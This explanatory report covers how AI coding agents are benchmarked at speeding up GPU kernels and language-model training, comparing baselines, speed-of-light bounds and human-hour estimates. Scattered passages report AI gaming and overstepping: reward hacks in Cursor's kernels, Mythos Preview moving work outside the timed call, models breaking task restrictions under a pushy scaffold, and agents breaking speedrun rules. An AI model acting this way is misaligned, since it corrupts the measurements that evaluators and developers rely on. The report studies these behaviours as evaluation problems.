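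Most of the failures would not show up when a kernel is tested alone. Some kernels called C++ code that torch.compile could not analyse, and others crashed on input shapes that the kernel tests had not included. These two problems account for 86% of the failures with a known cause. A few sets of kernels passed every separate check but ruined the model's output. For example, the image generator FLUX produced textures instead of pictures.

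Two correct runs of the same model can also differ slightly, so the team ran the production code twice to measure normal variation before judging the agents' outputs. It then removed faulty kernels from each set until the model worked, and timed what was left. The table shows results for kernels the agents wrote separately. The score is the speedup multiplied by a measure of correctness and by the share of models that worked, with each type of model counting equally.

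| Agent | Working models, out of 11 | Speedup of working models | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDA | 11 | 1.13× | 1.11 |
| Dr. Kernel | 9 | 0.98× | 0.63 |
| AKO | 7 | 1.15× | 0.42 |
| Claude Code | 6 | 1.09× | 0.35 |
| Codex | 5 | 0.96× | 0.11 |

AKO achieved the best speedup in any of these tests, 1.25×, with its second set. An agent that left the production code unchanged would score about 1.0, and only KDA beat that, scoring 1.11 and 1.03 with its two sets.

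The ranking is also very different from the one for separate kernels, where Claude Code matched or beat KDA at every level. Here, KDA scored three times as high as Claude Code. KDA runs on the same Claude model with a scaffold that adds planning and review, so these steps seem to have made its kernels more reliable rather than faster.

The gains varied widely between models. YOLOv10 became up to 2.2 times as fast and OpenFold3, which predicts protein structures, up to 1.7 times. The speed of language-model serving stayed within 6% of the production version, probably because engineers have put much more work into kernels for popular language models. The 30.3× speedup on part of YOLOv10 was possible only because the production code ran at less than a thirtieth of the speed the hardware allows. The strength of a production baseline can therefore vary greatly between tasks.

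*Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system* (Lin, Modi and colleagues) describes a test by NVIDIA and the coding-tool company Cursor. On matrix multiplication, one of the most heavily tuned operations, the agents' code reached 86% of the speed of NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, although it was up to 9% faster than cuBLAS on some small inputs. On one attention task, the agents' kernel was 1.84 times as fast as a human-tuned one from the FlashInfer library.

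They then put the attention kernel into SGLang, where it cut the wait for a language model's first token by only about 3%, because the attention step takes just 2 to 5% of the time the model needs to read a prompt. Even at 5%, a 1.84× kernel speedup should shorten that time by only about 2.3%. The reported 3% is slightly higher, perhaps because of timing noise or different input sizes.

### Scoring against the hardware: SOL-ExecBench

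A speed-of-light bound doesn't depend on how well someone tuned the baseline. Lin and colleagues at NVIDIA built SOL-ExecBench around such bounds in March 2026. To choose the tasks, they had a language model read the code of 124 AI models and extract 7,400 pieces of computation as separate PyTorch programs. They labelled each piece by 11 properties, such as its operation and number format, and drew a balanced sample.

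Experts and language models reviewed the sample, and then an agent tried to optimise every task. The team dropped any task where the agent could get a high speedup by exploiting an unclear description. They released 235 of the remaining 245 tasks and kept 10 for a competition. About a third of the released tasks involve attention, and 33 use low-precision 8-bit or 4-bit formats, which newer GPUs process especially fast.

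A program called SOLAR calculates the bound for each task, assuming ideal fusion. It traces the PyTorch code, counts the operations and the data that must move, and applies the formula for the shortest running time.

Lin and colleagues then combine the bound with a software baseline in a score:

score = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

Here T_k is the new kernel's running time, T_b is the baseline's and T_SOL is the bound. A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, and one at the bound scores 1. An incorrect kernel scores 0. The benchmark's overall score is the ordinary mean over all tasks.

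The choice of baseline still matters. The invented 1-millisecond kernel from the start of this section would get these scores:

| Baseline used in the formula | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain PyTorch, 20 ms | 0.98 |
| torch.compile, 6 ms | 0.93 |
| Expert library, 0.9 ms | 0.43 |

Lin and colleagues show that speedup over plain PyTorch is a poor guide to how much faster a kernel could still get. Across their agents' solutions, speedup had almost no correlation (0.10) with distance from the bound. Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times as long as the bound. Among kernels with a 3× speedup, some had closed less than 20% of the gap between PyTorch and the bound, and others more than 80%.

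They also report a correlation of 0.98 between their score and the share of this gap that a kernel closes, and they present this as evidence that the score works. But the formula guarantees a close match. If f is the share of the gap closed, and plain PyTorch is the baseline in both calculations, then:

score = 1 / (2 − f)

This equation still helps to interpret a score. NVIDIA's own agents had a median score of 0.732 against a plain PyTorch baseline, so they typically closed about 63% of the gap. The best of these solutions then became the baseline for later entrants, which made a score above 0.5 much harder to reach. Cursor's agents had a median of 0.56 against an optimised baseline of this kind, so they typically closed about 21% of the remaining gap. Their lower score does not mean their kernels were slower than NVIDIA's.

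### Results on SOL-ExecBench

Averages on the benchmark rose quickly in spring 2026. Lin and colleagues at Cursor had one agent plan the work and assign it to many others, which shared 27 B200 GPUs. They ran the system twice, once in CUDA with low-level machine instructions and once in CuTe DSL, a newer language that rarely appears in models' training data. A month later, doubleAI's *WarpSpeed approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (2026) reported better results from a much shorter search.

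| System | Search time | Tasks on which it beat the baseline | Average speedup over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's agents, April 2026 | 3 weeks | 63% | 1.38× |
| doubleAI's WarpSpeed, May 2026 | 1 day | 90% | 2.24× |

Amazon's agent in *CompoundingKernel* averages even higher, at 4.47×. NVIDIA can replace the baselines when it finds faster ones, so averages from different months may not be exactly comparable. The search times are also a poor measure of effort, because a company can use any number of GPUs in a day.

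Some of these gains come from weak baselines. WarpSpeed's fastest low-precision kernel, for an attention step with 4-bit numbers, ran almost at the speed-of-light bound and was 14.9 times as fast as the "optimised" baseline. That baseline must therefore have run at only about 7% of the possible speed. NVIDIA's agents were limited to PyTorch and standard Python packages, which probably kept them from fully using the chip's newest features.

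doubleAI also says that its system lost to Cursor's on only a handful of tasks, and that reward hacks in Cursor's kernels explain the largest of these losses. An average speedup can thus include false gains even on a benchmark that NVIDIA had hardened against them.

### The same idea on Huawei's chips

Most kernel benchmarks use NVIDIA hardware, and their tasks don't transfer easily to chips with a different design. *CANN BENCH* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sets 53 tasks for Huawei's Ascend 910B2, an AI chip that engineers program through Huawei's CANN software. Each task has 20 public test cases and 80 hidden ones, so an agent cannot tune its code to every test.

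Gao and colleagues base the bound on the chip's structure. An Ascend chip has six kinds of unit that can work at the same time. One multiplies matrices, one handles other arithmetic and four move data. For each possible way of organising the work, they calculate how long the busiest unit would need, and the shortest of these times is the bound. Moving data sets the bound in 63% of the 1,060 public test cases, and multiplying matrices in only 11%. Agents therefore need to manage memory well to score highly on this benchmark.

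Gao and colleagues score speed with the same formula as SOL-ExecBench, but speed earns at most 50 of the 100 points. Code that compiles earns 20, and correct results earn up to 30 more. A correct kernel that only matches the existing software's speed gets 75 points, so an agent could get a high total without making anything faster. Readers therefore need the speed score as well.

Gao and colleagues launched the benchmark before its public leaderboard was ready, and they describe its design without ranking any agents.

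### How agents beat a "hardware limit"

Zhang, Wu and colleagues reported in *Omokage* (November 2026) that several models wrote code that runs faster than the calculated limit. They gave 28 models 30 small programs in ordinary C, including matrix operations, grid simulations and shortest-path searches. Each model had to write a CUDA version of each program for NVIDIA's B300 GPU, with no limit on time or cost and no access to the test code.

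The score is the limit's running time divided by the kernel's, so a kernel that matches the limit scores 1×. Google's Gemini 4 Neon averaged 2.0× over the tasks it solved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.6×, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, reached 0.32×.

No program can exceed what the chip can physically do, but a calculated limit also depends on assumptions about how the program will do its work. The strongest models found methods that those assumptions didn't cover.

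Zhang and colleagues calculated most of the arithmetic limits from the speed of a B300's ordinary 32-bit units, which perform 75 trillion operations per second. The chip's matrix units perform 2,250 trillion per second in 16-bit formats. A program can use the matrix units for 32-bit multiplication by writing each number as the sum of three bfloat16 numbers and multiplying the parts. Each multiplication becomes nine, so the effective rate is 250 trillion per second, more than three times the assumed rate. The result is about as accurate as ordinary 32-bit multiplication. With this and similar tricks, none of which the instructions had suggested, 66 solutions ran faster than the calculated limit.

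In a grid simulation, each step calculates every point's new value from its neighbours. The hardware limit assumes that the program reads the whole grid from main memory and writes it back at every step. A program can instead load a small part of the grid onto the chip and calculate several steps before writing it back. Thirty-seven solutions beat the limit this way, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 12× on one task.

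**A different algorithm.** In the same task, a one-dimensional simulation, each step replaces every point with a fixed weighted average of nearby points. This multiplies each frequency in the data by a fixed factor, so 662 steps multiply it by that factor to the power of 662. A program can calculate that power directly instead of running every step. Gemini 4 Neon did this and reached a 201× speedup.

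Mathematicians already knew the third method for simple simulations, but engineers rarely use it because it skips the intermediate results that real applications often need. The 201× score is correct for the task, but the speedup would shrink or disappear in many practical programs.

A few results like this also raise Gemini 4 Neon's average considerably. On the 24 tasks where no model changed the algorithm, Opus 5.5 led with 1.61×, and Neon averaged 1.36×. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Neon may be better at finding new algorithms and Opus 5.5 at using the hardware's special features.

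The limits were also uncertain. Two AI models drafted them, and human researchers changed 9 of the 30 after checking them. The largest changes were to the simulations, where the drafts had assumed that data moves between the chip and main memory only once per run, while the researchers assumed that it moves at every step. For the six tasks with time steps, the revisions changed the limit by a factor of 1.7 to 26. Fewer of the same solutions would have beaten the limits as originally drafted.

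A score above the limit can also reveal a flawed task. In an earlier round, four models beat the limit on a shortest-path task by 24 to 78 times. The random test data contained so many connections of length zero that every shortest path had length zero, and the models' code exploited this. Zhang and colleagues then reran the test with measured delays between computers on the internet, and no solution to this task beat the limit.

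### Choosing a baseline

A researcher with an untuned PyTorch program wants to know how much computing time an agent could save. torch.compile is a fairer baseline for this than plain PyTorch because almost anyone can turn it on. A company that already uses vLLM needs a comparison with its current kernels. It also needs to time the whole model, since most of the winning kernel sets in FastKernels failed or gained little when tested that way. A speed-of-light bound is the best guide to whether more optimisation is worthwhile. If a kernel already runs at 95% of a well-calculated bound, further work can make it at most about 5% faster, unless someone finds a different method.

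The bound is also the best choice for comparing agents over several years, because software baselines keep improving. Gao and colleagues describe a kernel that is twice as fast as this quarter's software but only 1.4 times as fast as the next version, even though the kernel is unchanged. In daily tests over four months, Oliaro and colleagues found that the speed of production software changed by 1 to 9% for the median model. If an agent's average rises over the same period, part of the change may come from the baseline.

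In the invented example, a new version of torch.compile that took 3 milliseconds instead of 6 would cut the reported speedup from 6× to 3×. The kernel would still run at 60% of the speed-of-light bound. That percentage would change only if the evaluator moved to another chip or found a mistake in the bound.

The scores of SOL-ExecBench and CANN Bench lack this stability because both formulas also include a software baseline. A score of 1 always means a kernel has reached the calculated limit, but each time the benchmark's developers update the baseline, a kernel must run faster to score 0.5. Evaluators can avoid this problem by publishing running times in milliseconds, with the GPU model and its clock speed. Anyone can then recalculate an old score against a new baseline or a corrected bound.

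## What changes when the agent must speed up a whole training program?

Some tests give the agent a program that trains a small language model from start to finish and ask it to make the training faster. Such a program repeats one step many times. It loads a batch of text, has the model predict each next token, computes the gradients and passes them to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into small changes to the model's weights. The total time is roughly:

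training time = number of steps × time per step

Faster kernels shorten each training step. An agent working on the whole program can also load the next batch while the processor works on the current one, or store numbers in fewer bits. If the rules allow it, the agent can change the optimiser or the model itself so that the model learns more from each step and training takes fewer steps.

Suppose a run takes 1,000 steps of 100 milliseconds each, or 100 seconds. A change to the model makes each step 5% slower, but the model needs only 900 steps to learn as much. The run now takes 94.5 seconds, which is faster, but a harness that timed single steps would score the change as a slowdown.

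### Fixing the computation or fixing the target

If the agent must keep the computation the same, the harness can check the agent's work much as a kernel benchmark does, by running the old and new programs with the same starting weights and text and comparing the numbers they produce.

That comparison fails once the agent may change the optimiser, because a different optimiser is meant to produce different weights from the first step. The evaluator can then only test the trained model, usually by its validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not see in training. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 3.28 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 27, since e^3.28 is about 27.

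A task that fixes only a target loss allows many more changes:

| Change | Computation fixed | Only the target loss fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Fusing kernels | allowed | allowed |
| Loading data in the background | allowed | allowed |
| Lower precision | only within the tolerance | allowed if the model still reaches the target |
| A different optimiser | not allowed | allowed |
| Fewer training steps | not allowed | allowed |
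| A different model design | not allowed | allowed |

The freedom to change the whole training program makes the task more like research, but the check is also narrower. It scores the trained model with one number on one kind of text, so a program can pass with a trick that would not help with a larger model or a different data set.

### Anthropic's recurring test

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay on how much AI already speeds up the company's work, describes a test the company had been running on each new model. The model gets code that trains a small language model and must make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks.

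Anthropic describes the task as optimising a "CPU-only" training program in its system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The results therefore reflect how well a model can tune code for an ordinary processor, and none of the gain comes from CUDA or Triton kernels. Anthropic doesn't explain in either card what the correctness tests check, so it is unclear whether a model may, for example, train for fewer steps or must reproduce the original computation.

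Scoring works as follows. In each trial, the harness divides the training time of the original code by the fastest time that the model achieved with all the tests passing. The score is the average over the trials. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that a bug had affected every earlier result. The test ran on rented virtual machines that could have any of several processor types, and the speedup depended on which type a run happened to get. A processor that was simply twice as fast would make no difference if it ran both versions, but optimised code may rely on features that only some processors have. Anthropic fixed the processor type and ran the test again, with about 30 trials per model:

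| Model | Score before the fix | Score on fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2.99× | 3.95× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5× | 6.55× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16.53× | 16.45× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34× | 30.75× |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 51.91× | 60.81× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77× | 50.67× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not published | 32.64× |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | not published | 69.61× |
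| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | not published | 68.54× |

The well-known series of about 3×, 16.5×, 34× and 52× comes from the middle column. The rise is just as clear on fixed hardware. The hardware fix alone raised Opus 4.7's score by 46%. Mythos 5's new score is 34% higher than Mythos Preview's old one, but the improvement on equal hardware was 14%. The June card lists the previously published scores as 30.09× for Opus 4.6 and 42.42× for Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had printed 34× and 51.91× in April, and it does not explain the difference.

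Opus 4.8 scored well below its predecessor, Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic, it typically judged its result good enough after one round of further optimisation and stopped, although its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. The score therefore depends on how long a model keeps optimising as well as on its skill, and a change in when it stops can shift the score by a third.

Cheating can distort the results too, and this was the test in which Mythos Preview moved its work outside the timed call.

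### How much of the 70× was in the starting code?

Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and cautions against reading it as a real-world training speedup. It considers comparisons on the same task more informative, either between models or between a model and a skilled person, who would need four to eight hours to reach a 4× speedup.

A month after the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic published a direct test of this headroom. For the Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic added a harder version of the task that begins with code that is already optimised:

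| Model | Original starting code | Optimised starting code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.61× | 8.36× |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.54× | 14.19× |

Speedups were much smaller when measured against code that was already optimised. Anthropic does not say how fast that code was. If it was the expert solution that reaches 4×, Opus 5's 14× speedup would make its final program about 57 times as fast as the original code, fairly close to its score on the easier version. Mythos 5's final program would be about 33 times as fast as the original.

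Two models that tied on the easier version also get different scores on the harder one. On the easier version, both may have come close to the fastest program possible from the original code, leaving little room for the better model to score higher.

However, Anthropic also changed the prompt to what it calls a neutral one. In a separate kernel task, Anthropic found that a scaffold that kept asking the model whether it could do more often led models to break the task's restrictions for extra speed. Without such encouragement, a model may stop earlier, as Opus 4.8 did, so part of the drop on the harder version could reflect less effort.

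The series may end soon. In September 2026, Anthropic did not run its automated AI research tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, because recent models had exceeded the highest human results on many of them and the scores no longer significantly affected its risk decisions.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model in the least time, and all its rules and results are public. In *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, Jordan defines the task as training a neural network to a validation loss of 3.28 or less on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, using eight H100 GPUs. The target matches the loss that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reached when he reproduced the smallest version (124 million parameters) of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A second track starts from a model with 350 million parameters and has a target of 2.92.

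Karpathy's version took the equivalent of 45 minutes on this hardware. The record has since fallen to under a minute and a half:

| Date | Record on the main track |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| May 2026 | 1 minute 21 seconds |

According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record training time stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025. By then the program already combined a new optimiser, 8-bit arithmetic in its last layer, attention over shorter stretches of text and many other changes. Contributors still cut the time by another 20% between July and the autumn.

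METR analysed the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March 2026. Together they made training 31 times as fast, so the average record improved on the one before by a little under 5%. With help from Claude Code, a METR researcher sorted the records by where each idea came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and ideas that originated in the speedrun for 1.6. (The three factors multiply to roughly the total.)

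One record came from adopting a ready-made tool, FlexAttention, which runs many kinds of attention efficiently. When PyTorch released it, a contributor switched the program over to it and gained 30%. The third record instead used a new optimiser, Muon, which a contributor invented for it. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models, later used Muon in training.

The researcher also graded how hard each idea was to find. The two lower grades include updating a library, tuning a setting or adapting a known method with some expertise. Records in these grades produced a combined speedup of about 21×, and deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5 in the 31× total. The grades are one person's judgement, and the early records were set when there was the most slow code to improve. But the grades suggest that an agent could achieve a large speedup from the 2024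 starting point without inventing anything.

The measured speedup depends on the starting point here as much as in Anthropic's test. METR cites Parker Whitfill's estimate that training to the GPT-2 level is now 707 times as fast as with the original 2019 methods on the same hardware. The 31× and 707× figures describe nearly the same finished program. Hans Gundlach, measuring cost instead of time, estimates a gain of about 75× since 2019.

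### How many runs does a record need?

Two runs of the same training program rarely end at exactly the same loss, because they can start from different random weights and GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time. If an agent cuts a few too many training steps, the average final loss ends up slightly above the target, but an occasional run still falls below it. The agent can use such a run to show an apparent speedup.

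Suppose a training program has an average loss of 3.281, with a standard deviation of 0.0015 between runs. About one run in four will reach a target of 3.28. If one good run were enough for a record, anyone could set one by running the program a few times.

A convincing record therefore needs evidence about the program's average loss. If the measured average is a margin m below the target and single runs vary with a standard deviation s, the number of runs that keeps the risk of a lucky result to 1% is about:

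number of runs = (2.33 × s / m)²

With a standard deviation of 0.0015 and a margin of 0.001, a contestant needs about 12 runs. Halving the margin raises that to 49. In practice the number is slightly higher, because the contestant also has to estimate the standard deviation from the runs. Training for a few more steps widens the margin, so fewer runs are needed, but it adds to the recorded time.

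A recent record shows how small the gains from these trade-offs have become. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) and two classmates added a small trainable control to the model's attention layers, after dozens of failed experiments. The change let them drop 30 training steps and cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds. That 0.7% gain is too small to trust from a single timing, but dropping the steps is sure to save time overall if the control adds less time than those steps took. It is harder to establish that the shorter run still reaches a loss of 3.28 on average.

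Twelve such runs take only about 16 minutes on the eight GPUs. Repeating a leading company's largest training run twelve times would be far too expensive, so developers there have to accept weaker evidence that a shortcut has done no harm.

### From reproducing records to setting them

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, June 2025) was the first systematic test of agents on the speedrun, and agents only had to repeat what people had already done. It turns the record history into 19 tasks. In each task, the agent gets the training script of one record and has to match the improvements of the next. It can work without help or with hints in three formats, which range from pseudocode to a description in the style of a research paper.

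Zhao and colleagues used recent reasoning models and some of the best scaffolds available, but the agents struggled even with detailed hints. This was a poor result because the tasks came from the early part of the contest, when most records came from importing or adapting published techniques. The hint gave the agent the idea, so the agent only had to turn a description into working code that trained faster.

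Within a year, agents had helped to set new records. METR found four between late 2025 and early 2026 that the official history credits to an AI agent together with a person:

| Agent and developer | Record | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge, from Hiverge AI | 32nd | faster communication between GPUs and a change to the model's skip connections |
| Locus, from Intology | 60th | a fused kernel for computing the loss |
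| Aster, from Aster Lab | 69th | better memory access in a kernel |
| Station, from Dualverse AI | 72nd | a higher minimum learning rate and shorter texts early in training |

Locus and Aster did the kind of work that kernel benchmarks test. Station's changes affect how the model learns, so a benchmark that required the computation to stay the same would have rejected them. Station also found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, `window_size`, a bug that human contributors had missed for months.

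METR judged all four contributions to be shallow or moderate, but it did not find them clearly different from a random sample of recent human records. Four cases are too few to show whether agents' ideas are less original than people's. Specialist teams had built all four agents for this kind of research, and they did not disclose how much computing power they used, how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the work.

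These records do not show how an agent would score on the 2025 benchmark today, because they include only successes, while Zhao and colleagues also counted failures. Rerunning the old benchmark would not give a reliable answer either, because newer models may have seen the winning code in their training data. Starting from the latest record avoids the most direct form of this problem, though METR notes that the model could still have learned relevant ideas from published papers.

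An experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect shows more clearly what people do while agents work. It had Codex and Claude agents compete in a speedrun where the goal was to reduce the number of training steps, so faster kernels would not have helped. People intervened around 100 times across both agents. Most interventions were simple progress checks, but people also stepped in when an agent broke the contest's rules, spent too long on one method or needed a restart.

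People had to make one important correction early on, because the agents were aiming only to beat 3,500 steps even though their written instructions told them to keep improving on each new record. Human contestants later beat the agents' best result, and Prime Intellect started another overnight run to see how much further the agents could get. The agents could carry out long series of training experiments, but they still needed people to keep them to the rules and the goal.

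Even if an agent set a record entirely alone, that would not show that it could speed up the training of a leading model. METR points out that a trick that helps a model with 124 million parameters on eight GPUs may not help one with more than 100 billion. Muon carried over to much larger models, but researchers cannot tell from a record time on the small model which ideas will.

METR considers the long record history useful mainly for comparing agents with people. An evaluator can start an agent from any past record and compare its progress with what people achieved from the same point, knowing roughly how much work each human step took. METR has since run agents on the speedrun.

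## How many hours would a human engineer need for the same speedup?

The size of a speedup does not show how hard it was to achieve. A slow program may become ten times as fast after an hour's work, while a well-tuned kernel may gain only 5% after weeks. Evaluators therefore give people and agents the same task and compare their results over time, or they estimate how many hours a skilled engineer would need to match the agent (the human-hour equivalent).

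### RE-Bench and its nine kernel experts

METR published RE-Bench, an early comparison of AI agents and human experts, in November 2024. *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with METR's Neev Parikh, describes its seven tasks, each of which involves making code run faster, lowering a model's loss or raising a model's win rate. METR collected 71 attempts by 61 human experts, who had eight hours for each attempt.

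The kernel task was to compute a prefix sum, or running total, on a GPU. For the list 3, 1, 4, the running totals are 3, 4 and 8. An ordinary processor can do this with a short loop, but a GPU needs thousands of threads to work at once, which is awkward when each total depends on all the numbers before it. Programmers usually split the list into blocks, compute the running totals within each block, and then add the sum of all earlier blocks to those totals. A fast kernel reads and writes the list as few times as possible.

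Nine experts tried the task, and two of the models wrote faster kernels than any of them did. In the first KernelBench results, most models rarely beat plain PyTorch, but they had one attempt per task and no feedback, whereas METR let its agents test their code and counted the best of many attempts.

METR also recruited only nine experts. A tenth from the same pool would have had a one in ten chance of beating all nine. The result is good evidence that the models could beat a typical expert from the pool at this task, but weak evidence about how they compare with the best kernel engineers in the world.

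Averaged over all seven tasks, the result depended on the time allowed:

| Total time per task | Who scored higher |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | the best agents, by a factor of 4 |
| 8 hours | the human experts, narrowly |
| 32 hours | the human experts, by a factor of 2 |

Agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as people, which gave the agents a large early lead. People made better use of extra time. The 32-hour figure combines separate attempts and keeps the best result, rather than measuring one engineer's work over four days. An engineer who spent four days on the same code could have built on the first day's progress, so the experts' advantage might have been even larger.

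### Anthropic's human-hour equivalents

Anthropic expresses the human comparison as marks on a scale. In its system cards, certain speedups stand for a number of hours of skilled work:

| Task | Speedup | Human-hour equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel task | 4× | 1 hour |
| Kernel task | 200× | 8 hours |
| Kernel task | 300× | 40 hours |
| Training task | 4× | 4 to 8 hours |

The Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview cards both use the kernel marks, but neither explains how Anthropic chose them. The Opus 4.5 card introduces the first two with the words "we estimate". The Mythos Preview card adds the 40-hour mark and refers readers to the Opus 4.6 card for a description of the tasks.

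The training mark has a clearer origin, because an expert wrote a reference solution that reached the 4× speedup. Anthropic does not say whether anyone timed the expert. It does say that its time estimates for the cybersecurity challenges in the Opus 4.5 card draw on expert advice and human results, and it calls those estimates very rough.

Most of the marks for Anthropic's other AI research tasks are also 4, 8 or 40 hours (half a working day, a full day or a working week). Such round numbers look more like experts' judgements than averages of measured times. They can still be useful, but not for distinguishing 7 hours from 9.

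The number of hours a speedup represents also depends on the task. A 4× speedup counts as one hour of human work on the kernel task and at least four hours on the training task, presumably because the original kernel has more inefficiencies that an engineer can fix quickly.

### Why hours do not rise in step with the speedup

Suppose the original kernel takes 1,200 milliseconds. Anthropic's marks then imply this progress for a human engineer:

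| Hours of work | Speedup | Running time | Time saved since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1,200 ms | |
| 1 | 4× | 300 ms | 900 ms |
| 8 | 200× | 6 ms | 294 ms |
| 40 | 300× | 4 ms | 2 ms |

The engineer's speedup rises from 4× after one hour to 200× after 8 hours, but only to 300× after 40 hours, so the hours needed are not proportional to the speedup. Using the 8-hour average of 25× per hour would give 12 hours for 300× instead of 40, and about ten minutes for 4× instead of an hour.

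This pattern is plausible for optimisation work. Much of the early gain can come from standard changes, such as using all of a chip's parallel units. After that, the engineer has to find less obvious improvements in a program with little waste left.

Most scores fall between the marks or beyond the last one, so a reader who wants hours has to choose a curve. The simplest choice is a straight line between neighbouring marks. Another assumes that each further 1% of speedup raises the hours by a fixed percentage. Above 200×, the curve through Anthropic's two highest marks is:

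hours = 8 × (speedup / 200)^3.97

The exponent makes the formula give 40 hours at 300×. Between 4× and 200×, the same method gives an exponent of only 0.53. The two methods give these estimates for the published scores:

| Model | Best speedup | Hours, straight line | Hours, fixed percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard scaffold | 190× | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 252× | 25 | 20 |
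| Claude Mythos Preview | 399× | 72 | 125 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, experimental scaffold | 427× | 81 | 162 |

The methods roughly agree between the marks but differ by up to a factor of two above 300×. Anthropic's marks support only the conclusion that the two highest scores would take an engineer more than 40 hours. An engineer who did not think of the right approach might never reach 427×.

The upper part of the scale is very sensitive to small changes. With the formula above, a 10% higher speedup raises the estimate by 46%. A different processor or a lucky timing could add a day to the estimate without any improvement in the code.

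### Below 8 hours and above 40 with the same model

Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 190× speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold, just below the 8-hour mark, and 427× with an experimental scaffold, well above the 40-hour mark. The second speedup is only 2.2 times the first, but that was enough to pass both marks because they are so close together at the top of the scale.

Anthropic does not say in the Mythos Preview card what the experimental scaffold did differently or how much more computing it used. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 achieved a smaller speedup than the older Opus 4.5, which reached 252×, so those two results alone would have made the newer model seem worse at kernel work.

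Luck may explain part of this, since all these scores are the best of several attempts. Opus 4.5's best attempt reached 252×. Its mean was lower, though Anthropic reports only that it exceeded 100×. By the two methods above, 100× corresponds to 4.4 to 5.5 hours of human work, and 252× to 20 to 25 hours. The human marks presumably refer to one engineer making one attempt, so the comparison favours the agent unless its failed and slower attempts are also counted.

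Anthropic designed these tasks to help rule out dangerous levels of skill in AI research, for which a low score would have been useful evidence. Mythos Preview passed every 4-hour and 8-hour mark in the set and two of the three 40-hour marks, so, as Anthropic acknowledges, the tasks can no longer be used to show that a model falls short. These results don't establish that the model could do any job that takes an engineer a week. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic described the tasks as short pieces of work that a junior researcher might encounter in a day, without the planning and collaboration that longer projects need.

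### A hiring test measured in clock cycles

Anthropic has much better human data from a test it used to hire performance engineers. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume, who designed the test and helps lead the performance optimisation team, describes how it worked and why the company retired it.

Applicants had to speed up a program for an imaginary AI chip, which Hume simulated in Python. The chip resembles Google's TPUs. Programmers decide what to keep in its small, fast memory, and they can apply one instruction to many numbers or use several parts of the chip in the same clock cycle. The program sends many items through a decision tree in parallel, but applicants began with code that did everything in sequence. The simulator counts clock cycles, so the results avoid the timing noise of a real GPU.

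More than 1,000 applicants have completed the test since early 2024. They initially had four hours and could use AI tools. In 2025, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 outperformed almost all applicants' four-hour results. Hume then used Opus 4 to find where it began to struggle, made that the new starting point, and shortened the test to two hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 passed the hiring threshold of this second version in under an hour, then stopped because it concluded that memory bandwidth prevented further gains. The structure of the problem allows a way around this limit, though most people miss it too. When Hume told the model how few cycles were possible, it found the workaround and continued. After two hours, its score matched the best human result for that time limit.

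The hint makes this run less than a fair contest, since Hume does not mention giving it to applicants. But Opus 4.5 also beat the human two-hour results in Anthropic's internal test harness, which gives the model more computing and lets it keep working:

| Solution | Time | Clock cycles | Speedup over the two-hour test's starting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, internal harness | many hours | 2,164 | 8.6× |
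| Best human result, with help from Claude 4 | 2 hours | about 1,790 | about 10× |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session | about 2 hours | 1,790 | 10× |
| Claude Opus 4.5, internal harness | 2 hours | 1,579 | 11.7× |
| Claude Opus 4.5, internal harness | 11.5 hours | 1,487 | 12.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved harness | many hours | 1,363 | 13.6× |
| Best human result, unlimited time | not published | well below 1,363 | above 13.6× |

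The speedups use a starting point of 18,532 cycles, from Mintlify-hosted documentation for the public version of the test. The same documentation lists 1,790 cycles as an 82.5× speedup because it compares against the public version's completely unoptimised code, which takes 147,734 cycles. People who took the two-hour test started with code that was already eight times as fast, so their two hours can account for only a speedup of about 10×.

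As on Anthropic's kernel task, later hours produced much less speedup than the first ones. Opus 4.5's first two hours in the harness removed 91% of the cycles, and another 9.5 hours removed only 6% of the rest. The improved harness then cut the count by a further 8%, though that run also took many hours.

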